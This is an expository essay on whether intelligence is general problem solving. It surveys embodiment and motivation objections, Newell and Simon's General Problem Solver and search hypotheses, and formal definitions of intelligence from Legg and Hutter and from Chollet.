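# Is intelligence general problem solving? The definition, the objections from body, motive and social learning, and what they mean for forecasts

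## The definition and the objections to it

General problem solving is the capacity to reach goals in many kinds of task by methods that are not specific to any one of them. A person who can plan a journey and follow a legal argument has this capacity, but a program that can only play chess does not, however well it plays. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) regard this capacity as intelligence itself and expect machines to reproduce it. The AI company DeepMind has described its long-term aim as solving intelligence by developing "more general and capable problem-solving systems" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024).

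Critics think this definition leaves out much of what makes human intelligence work. Some point to embodiment, having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Others point to needs and motives. People get hungry, get frightened and want several things at once, and they have intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore or learn that does not depend on external reward. Still others point to the long human childhood and to social learning, which is learning from others through observation, imitation or teaching. Over generations, social learning produces cumulative culture, knowledge that grows beyond what one person could invent.

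The present dispute is mainly about language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Developers usually train them further to follow instructions and use tools. A language model has no body, but it can have an environment, which is whatever a system observes and acts on. An environment can be physical, like a kitchen, or digital, like a folder of files. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for a machine with roughly human breadth of ability. It has no agreed definition, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, and the differences between the rival definitions matter a good deal.

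### Three claims inside one thesis

People who say that intelligence is general problem solving usually mean three things at once:

1. Intelligence is general problem solving.
2. A machine can carry out the procedure by which general problem solving works.
3. A machine that carries it out will match human minds.

These are a definition, a claim about what machinery can do, and a prediction. Accepting one does not require accepting the others. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, an early landmark of AI, rests on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (text reproduced by Dr. Dobb's). This is a very strong form of the claim about machinery, but it does not define intelligence, so someone who thinks emotion is a feature of intelligence could accept it.

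A critic may accept the definition but deny that a machine can carry out the procedure. One old argument holds that people are not machines, because machines follow rules and no complete set of rules governs what a person does. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that this confuses rules of conduct, which a person can consciously obey, with laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Such laws could govern people even if no complete set of rules of conduct exists, and failing to find the laws is weak evidence that there are none. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to untried numbers from the replies already seen.

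A critic can also reject only the definition. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2024), considers the possibility that all human thinking involves some hidden underlying state that requires the senses. A critic could then insist that a machine without that state only "schminks", Chalmers's word for a process that meets every conceptual requirement of thinking but lacks the hidden state. This critic can still grant that the machine will prove every theorem a person can. Chalmers doubts that the word would matter much, since he would put a machine that schminks on a par with a person who thinks.

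People can agree that problem solving is intelligence and that machines can do it, yet still dispute the prediction because human minds do other things too. The dispute is partly about the word "match", which may refer to a mind's results or to how it gets them. A machine could equal people at every task and still work very differently. Whether the prediction would then have failed depends on which kind of match it refers to.

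### Three readings of an objection

The objection that intelligence needs a body is also ambiguous. It could mean that a body is part of what intelligence is (a constitutive claim). It could mean that one needs a body to acquire intelligence, even if the body is no part of it (a causal claim). Or it could mean that one needs a body to do everything people do, whatever intelligence is (a practical claim). The objections from motives and from society are ambiguous in the same way.

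Whether a person paralysed from birth lacks anything that intelligence requires depends on how the body matters to intelligence. If bodily movement is part of intelligence, she must have less intelligence than other people, however well she reasons. On the causal reading, the answer depends on her history, because paralysis may have closed off one way of learning to think while leaving others open. On the practical reading, her intelligence may be complete even though she cannot do some things, such as ride a bicycle.

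Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a hereditary disease that severely weakens the muscles, come fairly close to this case. Those with type 2, the intermediate form, cannot crawl or walk, though most learn to sit at the normal age, according to *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*. A systematic review, *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, describes a 2002 study in which von Gontard and colleagues gave standard intelligence tests to 96 patients aged 6 to 18 and compared them with 45 unaffected siblings and 59 other healthy children. The patients had normal intelligence, with no difference between the three types of the disease. Adolescent patients scored higher than the controls, probably because they had developed strategies to compensate for their physical handicap.

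This counts against the view that crawling and walking are part of intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about the most severe paralysis. Of the 261 patients in the original sample, 128 had died, most of them with the most severe form, and the researchers excluded six others for language difficulties. The reviewers therefore note a selection bias. Type 2 also begins between 6 and 18 months of age, so many of these children first had some months of more normal movement.

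Some evidence points the other way. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* reports two children with this severe form of the disease who had significant cognitive impairment, along with very little movement and no speech from an early stage. The paper suggests that limits on movement and speech together may contribute to the impairment. Two cases are too few to show whether it came from the loss of movement, the loss of conversation, or a direct effect of the disease on the brain. Partly to avoid that last problem, *Characteristics of intellectual development in children diagnosed with arthrogryposis multiplex congenita* studies children with a different condition, in which stiff joints and weak muscles limit movement from birth without the brain damage that complicates studies of cerebral palsy. It starts from the claim in developmental psychology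 that handling objects helps children move from concrete actions to abstract thought.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains what studies of people born without upper limbs could establish. If these people do as well as others on a task, then experience of moving one's own arms is not necessary for that task. That result counts against the constitutive claim and against the strict causal claim that nobody can acquire the ability without the experience. It is compatible with the milder causal claim that the experience helps. A deficit would be harder to interpret, because we would expect one whether movement is part of the ability or only a usual way to acquire it.

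A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that a paralysed person still has a body and still sees, hears, feels pain and gets hungry. A purer test would be a human being born with no working senses, including bodily ones. Chalmers knows of no such case and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think, at least with ordinary biology and present medicine. Yet he argues that thinking without senses is possible in principle. He imagines an artificial system that begins with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and finds no good reason to call this impossible. These positions are consistent because what human development requires is a separate question from what thinking is, and a machine might acquire by other means what a child can acquire only through its senses.

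Chalmers also distinguishes a weak version of the constitutive claim, that the body is part of some thinking, from a strong version, that it is part of all thinking. He finds the weak version far more plausible. He argues that a being without senses could not fully grasp the concept of red or know how to ride a bicycle, but that its ability to do arithmetic would be unaffected. Only the strong version implies that a machine without a body could not think at all.

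### Turing's child machine and Neisser's complaint

The objections are nearly as old as the programme itself, and Turing raised some of them. He wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and it stayed unpublished during his lifetime (*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*). In it he considered a machine with a body but proposed a brain largely without one. He also wrote that an isolated person develops little intellectual power, and that human intelligence realises its potential only through suitable education. He suggested that a human infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine", a network without a designed structure, and described how a teacher might organise simple machines of this kind through rewards and punishments.

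In his better-known paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He deliberately kept the body out of the contest by using written messages, explaining that he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

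Turing then asked how anyone could write a program good enough to play the imitation game. He said he would be surprised if it needed more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again, using judgment to improve it faster than natural selection would.

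This machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. Turing thought that hardly mattered, and cited Helen Keller, the deafblind American author, as proof that education needs only two-way communication between teacher and pupil. But Keller had touch, taste, smell and her bodily senses, as Chalmers notes, and she was not deaf or blind from birth. Her education shows that a pupil can learn without sight and hearing, but not that a pupil can learn without a body.

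Turing was more careful about motives. He treated rewards and punishments as signals that made the preceding events more or less likely to recur, without assuming that the machine had feelings. Because the amount of information these signals give a pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, he thought the teacher also needed an "unemotional" channel, such as a symbolic language. He was unsure whether to start with an abstract activity like chess or to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both.

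In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in *Science* that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought. He named three features of human thinking that he found in no existing or contemplated program: it belongs to a cumulative process of growth, it begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses them, and it serves many motives at once, as almost all human activity does. Although Herbert Simon had helped to write the General Problem Solver, an early program for many kinds of problem, he quoted the list in full in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) and conceded most of it. He agreed that development played a small role in the programs of the day and emotion almost none, and that most of them pursued a single top-level goal. But he argued that programs could have emotional controls and several motives.

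Neisser's list is strongest against the prediction that problem-solving machines will match human minds, if matching means working in the same way. The list does not by itself show that a program without emotions lacks intelligence. Neisser would also have needed the constitutive claim, that emotion is part of what intelligence is. That claim does not follow from the fact that human thinking always comes with emotion, since human thinking always comes with a heartbeat too. His remark about contemplated programs was also too sweeping about growth, because thirteen years earlier Turing had contemplated a program that would grow. Turing had built a simple child machine and taught it a few things, though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

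### What the choice of definition decides

The disagreement over the definition matters because researchers use definitions of intelligence to decide what to build and to judge their progress. Burck (1964) had already pointed to the problem in the magazine article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, observing that if intelligence is merely the ability to adjust to an environment, the living world is full of it and computers have none, since even the lowest species can live and reproduce without human instruction.

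The definitions of AGI that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect disagree in the same way. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should enter an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues, leaves out physical tasks and considers only what a system can accomplish, regardless of the process inside it. A language model with no body might do very well by that standard but would fail Wozniak's test, as would a person paralysed from birth who has no help. This suggests that the coffee test measures a practical ability and is a poor guide to whether somebody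 is intelligent.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no such choice is neutral. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and leaving physical tasks out of AGI ranks mental work above manual work. They also warn against using a definition to settle the empirical question of whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. The warning applies both to critics who include the body in the definition of intelligence and to defenders who exclude it, since neither choice shows whether machines need bodies.

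The same machines can look advanced or stagnant depending on how progress is measured. Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes measuring it by how few settings a human designer has to choose for a system. Kriuk grants that large models have triumphed in the range of tasks they cover, but finds that their growth has contributed essentially nothing to their ability to change their own structure to suit a problem. The choice of measure also affects forecasts. One forecaster may be predicting when software will do most paid office work, and another when a robot will be able to work in an unfamiliar kitchen. If both call the event AGI, their dates can be decades apart even if they agree about when each event will happen.

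## Intelligence as search for a solution

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the problem-solving view of intelligence its most influential early form. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they measured a system's intelligence by how well it achieves stated ends despite the variations, difficulties and complexities of its task. In their theory, a system does this by searching for a solution, and because it has limited time and memory, it shows intelligence by choosing well what to try next. They and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation had written programs in the late 1950s to show that such a search could work.

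### The Logic Theorist

It was already widely accepted that people solve problems by trying out possibilities and judging partial results, but nobody had shown how a sequence of simple steps could solve a hard problem. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) offered a program called the Logic Theorist as an explanation. They argued that if a program made only of definite, elementary steps can find proofs, then successful problem solving requires nothing more than such steps. Their theory dealt mainly with the control system that connects an organism's senses to its muscles, and it set aside most questions about sensing and moving.

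The researchers gave the Logic Theorist the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's classic of modern logic, and asked it to prove the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in order. It could use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. The main exhaustive method the researchers had devised as an alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. The program did this with heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising possibilities but don't guarantee success.

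The researchers then erased the theorems the program had proved and had it retry Theorem 2.12, which it had earlier proved in about ten seconds. It failed. When they gave it one earlier theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Newell and colleagues took this sensitivity to hints and to the order of problems as a sign that the program resembled a human solver. That is fairly weak evidence, since any prover that builds on earlier results will do better when it has more of them. Their better argument was that the program worked, and that no rival theory of problem solving had shown that its mechanisms would work. Simon was confident enough to make bold public forecasts about AI in 1957 and 1965.

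### Problem spaces

In *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1988) explains the mature theory with a puzzle that a nine-year-old girl, "Cathy", solved aloud. Three men named Large, Medium and Small want to cross a river. They weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat holds only 200 pounds.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, here which bank each man and the boat are on. An operator is an action that turns one state into another. Anderson (1993) describes an operator by what must be true before it can apply and what it then changes. Cathy's only operator was to sail the boat across with a permitted load. A goal test checks whether a state is a solution, here whether all three men have reached the far bank. The starting state, the operators and the goal test together make up a problem space, and they fix which states a solver could reach.

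This problem space is tiny, with at most sixteen states, because the three men and the boat can each be on one of two banks. Five crossings solve the puzzle. Medium and Small cross together, Medium brings the boat back, Large crosses alone, Small brings the boat back, and Medium and Small cross again.

If every state leads to B new states, a search tree D steps deep grows as B to the power D. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes searched trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon therefore denied that the amount of search measures intelligence. A solver who knows enough can go straight to the goal, and has to search only where that knowledge runs out. They thought that master-level chess might require a store of about 50,000 familiar patterns, each linked to suitable actions.

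This is a good reply to the objection that experts do not seem to search much. But they were too pessimistic about brute-force search, which they thought an unpromising route to good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used enormous searches to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### Means-ends analysis

Newell, Shaw and Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 to separate the general part of problem solving from the details of any one task. Its main heuristic was means-ends analysis, which works like this:

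1. Compare the present state with the goal and note the differences.
2. Choose the most important difference.
3. Find an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the operator applies, use it and return to step 1. If it does not, set a subgoal of reaching a state where it would apply, and pursue the subgoal in the same way.

The subgoals allow the method to take steps that seem to lead away from the goal. For instance, Large cannot cross the river while the boat is on the far bank, so someone has to bring it back, even though that takes him away from where he wants to be.

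*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) works through a simple problem in logic. The program must turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using only permitted rules. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the later part of a trace of this problem. The whole solution runs as follows.

| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that GPS applied |
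|---|---|---|
| R and (if not-P then Q) | The two halves are in the wrong order | R1: swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or" |
| (if not-P then Q) and R | The left half has "if-then" where the goal has "or" | R6: replace "if A then B" with "not-A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | R1 again |
| (Q or P) and R | None | None needed |

The table leaves out a false start. GPS first tried to remove the "if-then" with a different rule, R5. R5 did not fit the expression, so GPS set a subgoal of changing the expression until it did. That would have meant removing a difference no easier than the original one, so GPS dropped the subgoal and tried R6. It went through sixteen goals in all to apply three rules. Nobody had specified which rules to use or in what order.

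### What the programmers supplied

The core of GPS dealt only with abstract "objects", "operators" and "differences", and contained nothing about logic or rivers. For each kind of problem, programmers had to write what Newell called a task environment. The one for logic included a way to represent expressions, a list of operators, routines that detected differences, a ranking of those differences, and a "table of connections" that linked each kind of difference to the operators that might reduce it.

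The task environments were a substantial share of the work. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment another 2,100, and a second environment, for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, 900. In this puzzle, another river crossing, the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The programmers had to write a special routine for the crossings because the format used for the rules of logic did not suit them.

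GPS had worked on only three different tasks when George Ernst, a researcher at Carnegie, set out to test how general it was. He eventually considered eleven. Newell described the work in an essay for *Computer Science 1966 Research Review*, by Nickerson, Newell and colleagues (1966). One of the tasks was symbolic integration, whose goal is naturally stated as "an expression that contains no integral sign". The original GPS could not represent that goal, because it accepted only a definite expression as a target. A yes-or-no test for integral signs would not have been enough, since means-ends analysis also requires a way to identify how the present state differs from the goal. Ernst had to give GPS a new way to describe objects. According to Newell, additions of this kind only kept GPS's power from falling as the range of tasks grew, and did not make it a more powerful problem solver.

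Ernst and Newell took up the same difficulty in a conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967), and published a book-length case study of GPS in 1969. The research supports the claim that one procedure can handle many kinds of task. It gives much less support to the claim that one machine can handle a new kind of task alone, because Ernst worked out how to make each task fit GPS.

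### Two hypotheses about intelligence

In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon drew two hypotheses from twenty years of such programs. The first, about what kind of system can be intelligent, concerns physical symbol systems. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can combine into expressions, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, and the system interprets the expression by carrying out that process. General-purpose computers closely fit this description.

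The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By general intelligent action, Newell and Simon meant intelligence of the same scope as we see in people. In their account, the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. This standard is much more demanding than proving theorems, and they admitted that programs for vision, speech and robot movement had not come close to human levels. It also does not explain where the system's ends come from.

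Their second hypothesis, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one passes the test for a solution.

The first hypothesis contains two claims, marked by the words "necessary" and "sufficient". The sufficiency claim is that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon's evidence was the growing list of programs that did something intelligent. The necessity claim is that every system with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. For this they relied on psychology, where programs could reproduce much of what people did and said as they solved problems aloud. They also pointed out that nobody had proposed a specific alternative.

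Neural networks now offer an alternative. A neural network consists of many simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Language models are networks of this kind, and nobody writes rules or symbols into their connections by hand. If such a network has general intelligence, the necessity claim can be defended only if analysis finds a symbol system in the network. The fact that the network runs on a digital computer is not enough, because Newell and Simon explicitly claimed more than that a universal computer could be intelligent. Their claim was about the architecture of the intelligent system itself.

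A better reply for a defender is that a network might implement a symbol system that nobody designed. The definition of designation is quite permissive, so a pattern of activity inside a network might designate a city if it lets the network's behaviour depend on facts about that city. Language models can also write out intermediate steps, revise them, and run programs they have written, which looks a lot like interpretation. So the necessity claim is still open, but it can no longer be supported by the absence of rivals.

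The success of neural networks does not refute the sufficiency claim, because both approaches could work. A symbol system is also a universal machine, so a large enough one could simulate any network that runs on a computer. If running the network is enough for intelligence, that symbol system would be intelligent too. But this defence makes the claim much less interesting, because Newell and Simon wanted to find out how to organise a symbol system so that it behaves intelligently, and simulating a trained network leaves nearly all of that work to the training.

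Search has fared better than hand-written rules. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a tree search with neural networks that proposed promising moves and evaluated positions. The networks had learned the kind of selectivity that Newell and Simon thought good search required.

### Who frames the problem?

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the hard part was done before GPS ran. Someone had already decided what the states were, which actions mattered and what would count as success. Hubert Dreyfus, the programme's best-known philosophical critic, pressed this point, but Newell had conceded the facts behind it in his 1966 essay for Nickerson and colleagues. He wrote that all the successes of problem-solving programs so far had come from an investigator who chose a task, discovered a suitable problem space and programmed a computer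 to search it.

Newell used a game called Number Scrabble to show why the choice of space matters. Two players take turns to draw from the numbers 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people would have to do some arithmetic to play it. But if you arrange the numbers in a square with rows 2-9-4, 7-5-3 and 6-1-8, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and the game becomes noughts and crosses. An exhaustive search would explore the same tree in both versions, but a solver that learns from the game would probably learn different things from each. Someone who knows it as noughts and crosses might invent a three-dimensional version, which is unlikely to occur to someone who knows it as a game about sums.

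Robert Balzer, also at Carnegie, worked on a harder case, a puzzle about a line of soldiers who must all fire at the same moment, although each can communicate only with his immediate neighbours and can be in only a small, fixed number of internal states. The same scheme has to work for a line of any length. Balzer found by hand an eight-state solution that took the shortest possible time. He then wrote search programs, which showed that four states could never be enough. The programs also found variants of his eight-state solution, but only after he had supplied much of what seemed necessary from the original.

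The programs searched through sets of rules for a soldier's next state. Balzer had thought about signals that travel down the line, reflect and cross, which the statement of the puzzle doesn't mention. When he expressed some of these ideas as restrictions on the rules, the programs searched more promising sets. He found no way to express the most important idea, a soldier who marks the middle of a stretch of the line.

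Newell and Simon answered that choosing a representation may itself be a kind of search, through a space of possible representations instead of possible solutions. Their example was a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, where the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take practically forever. But the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon said they would give high marks for intelligence to a system that found this argument, but admitted that the search for representations was "largely unexplored territory".

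The answer is coherent, but it was a research plan, not yet a result. A search through representations needs its own starting point, operators and test, and somebody has to supply those too. The test is especially difficult to supply, because it is often hard to tell that a representation is good until it has led to a solution. The regress could stop if one starting space could express almost any problem, but GPS had no such space.

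The theory did include framing. VanLehn describes it as splitting problem solving into understanding, which produces the problem space, and search, which works within it. The two often alternate. Before moving anyone, Cathy had to understand the puzzle, and she apparently assumed that the men could not swim across and that the river's current did not matter. In a simple puzzle like hers, the instructions and some common sense supply everything the solver needs, but few problems outside the laboratory come with such instructions. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts that Newell spent much of his later career on the inflexibility of the early programs, and that this work culminated in a more general system called Soar.

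The objection applies differently to language models. Anyone can give one the river puzzle in plain English, without a table of connections. Ordinary language may be the rich starting space that GPS lacked. However, these models learn from text full of problems that people have already framed, including many river crossings. A correct answer to a familiar puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a model could come up with something like Balzer's travelling signals for a problem that nobody had yet described in that way.

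## Intelligence as reaching goals and learning skills in many environments

Newell and Simon's theory describes how an intelligent system works. Another approach defines intelligence by results alone, so it can apply equally to a symbol system, a neural network or a person. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known definition of this kind. It condenses experts' definitions of human intelligence into one idea: the more kinds of environment an agent can reach its goals in, and the better it does so, the more intelligent it is.

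### Legg and Hutter's formula

In this model, an agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments, so the model can represent almost any game or task. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal, which can't understand an explanation of what the trainer wants but can learn which behaviour brings food.

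In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player should notice this after enough rounds and switch.

Success in a single environment may be luck. For example, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each yes wins the note, but the player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no to that note and survive. Yes is still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows, so a measure of intelligence has to cover many environments.

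There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the correct answer, which suggests a preference for simplicity is part of what they test.

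To make "simple" precise, Legg and Hutter used Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print them. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). The intelligence of an agent π is then

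Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments that never pay more than 1 in total.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low on this measure, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would do better, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do, but they thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

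### Choosing the weights

Suppose there are only two environments. The shortest program is 3 bits long for the first and 10 bits for the second, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and nothing in the second. Agent B earns 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1.0 in the second.

| | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second environment | Score with lengths of 3 and 10 bits | Score with lengths of 10 and 3 bits |
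|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

With the original lengths, A looks much more intelligent, because B's perfect result in the second environment adds less than 0.001 to its score. But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it, much as the length of an ordinary program depends on the programming language. Choosing a reference machine that swaps the two lengths would, without any change in either agent, give B a much higher score than A.

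A theorem limits this problem. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a fixed program, so changing machines changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter found this somewhat reassuring but admitted that a different machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. The theorem limits the problem less than it seems to, because the number of bits is an exponent in the formula. The seven-bit changes in the example multiply one environment's weight by 128 and divide the other's by 128.

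Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far a bad choice of weights can distort the scores. They described an environment in which the agent's first action decides everything. One action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, with rewards scaled so that the total can't exceed 1. They gave this environment 99.9% of the weight, which the rules allow. An agent that chooses heaven then scores above 0.999 and one that chooses hell scores below 0.001, and what either does later hardly matters. This weighting is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to the length of every other program.

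The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI considers every computable environment that could explain its experience, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same weights as it does. But Leike and Hutter could choose other weights that favor environments where AIXI's first action cuts off all later reward, so that it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They could also choose weights under which an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

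These examples are rigged, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their worst cases unnatural. A defender of the measure could therefore insist on a natural machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard. So the result shows that the formula doesn't give every agent a single objective score. It is a much weaker objection to the informal definition, because any overall score for performance at many tasks requires a decision about how much each task matters.

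*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. Even if we should expect simple explanations to be true, it does not follow that success in a simple environment shows more intelligence than success in a complex one. Legg and Hutter's answer is that a measure should, on average, reward agents that prefer simple explanations, and it will do so only if simple environments carry more weight. This is reasonable if the world is simple in the relevant way, but the definition can't establish that it is.

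Nobody can compute the measure exactly, whatever machine they choose. To find K(μ), you have to check whether any shorter program produces μ. Some of those programs run for a very long time and some run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. You may find shorter and shorter programs for an environment without ever being sure you have found the shortest. Legg and Hutter accepted this, saying they had offered a definition and not a practical test. They suggested estimating the score by testing an agent in a large random sample of simulated environments, and Legg and Veness worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

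### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measures of performance miss something more basic. He argued that developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

He gives the example of a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would be no better at learning a second game than it was at learning the first. We could infer from its skill how much data it had, but very little about its intelligence.

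Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and we can reasonably infer that the player could learn other difficult things. We can't infer the same of a chess program whose programmers did the learning. Chollet attributes the intelligence in that case to the programmers and none to the program.

He therefore defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where the skills are at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts to learn. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

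value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the system's score. Chollet measures the last three quantities by program length, as Legg and Hutter measure complexity:

- Priors are the fraction of the shortest adequate solution that the system's starting knowledge already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training, divided by the length of that solution.
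- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing once you have both the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does as well as possible in training.

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 1.9. The first scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, although both end up equally skilled.

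This measure answers the objection that developers can give a system skill by supplying built-in knowledge or data. If they build in the whole solution, the system has nothing left to add to it, so the generalisation difficulty and the score are both close to zero. If they supply so much data that the shortest program for the training cases also handles every test case, the difficulty is zero. The operators, differences and tables that Newell's colleagues wrote for each new task given to the General Problem Solver would count as priors and lower the program's score.

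Generalisation difficulty works against a simple reading of Occam's razor. In Chollet's example, a system has to label points on a line as true or false. It learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero", but the rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. An intelligent system may therefore need to keep information that its experience so far has given it no reason to keep.

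Intelligence may be more than efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to such efficiency, but accepts that it is one way in which intelligence shows itself. Legg and Hutter had already rejected definitions that refer to efficiency. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

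The rat is a good objection to counting brain size or computing power, but Chollet's formula counts information. The two sides are closer on this point than they seem, because an agent that learns quickly also does better on Legg and Hutter's measure. Their main disagreement is about built-in knowledge. If a machine used a gigantic table of prepared answers to succeed in a vast range of environments, Legg and Hutter would call it highly intelligent regardless of how it worked, while Chollet would give it a score near zero. Legg and Hutter's measure is relevant to an employer who needs a job done tomorrow, but Chollet's is more useful for judging how a machine will cope with a job that nobody prepared it for.

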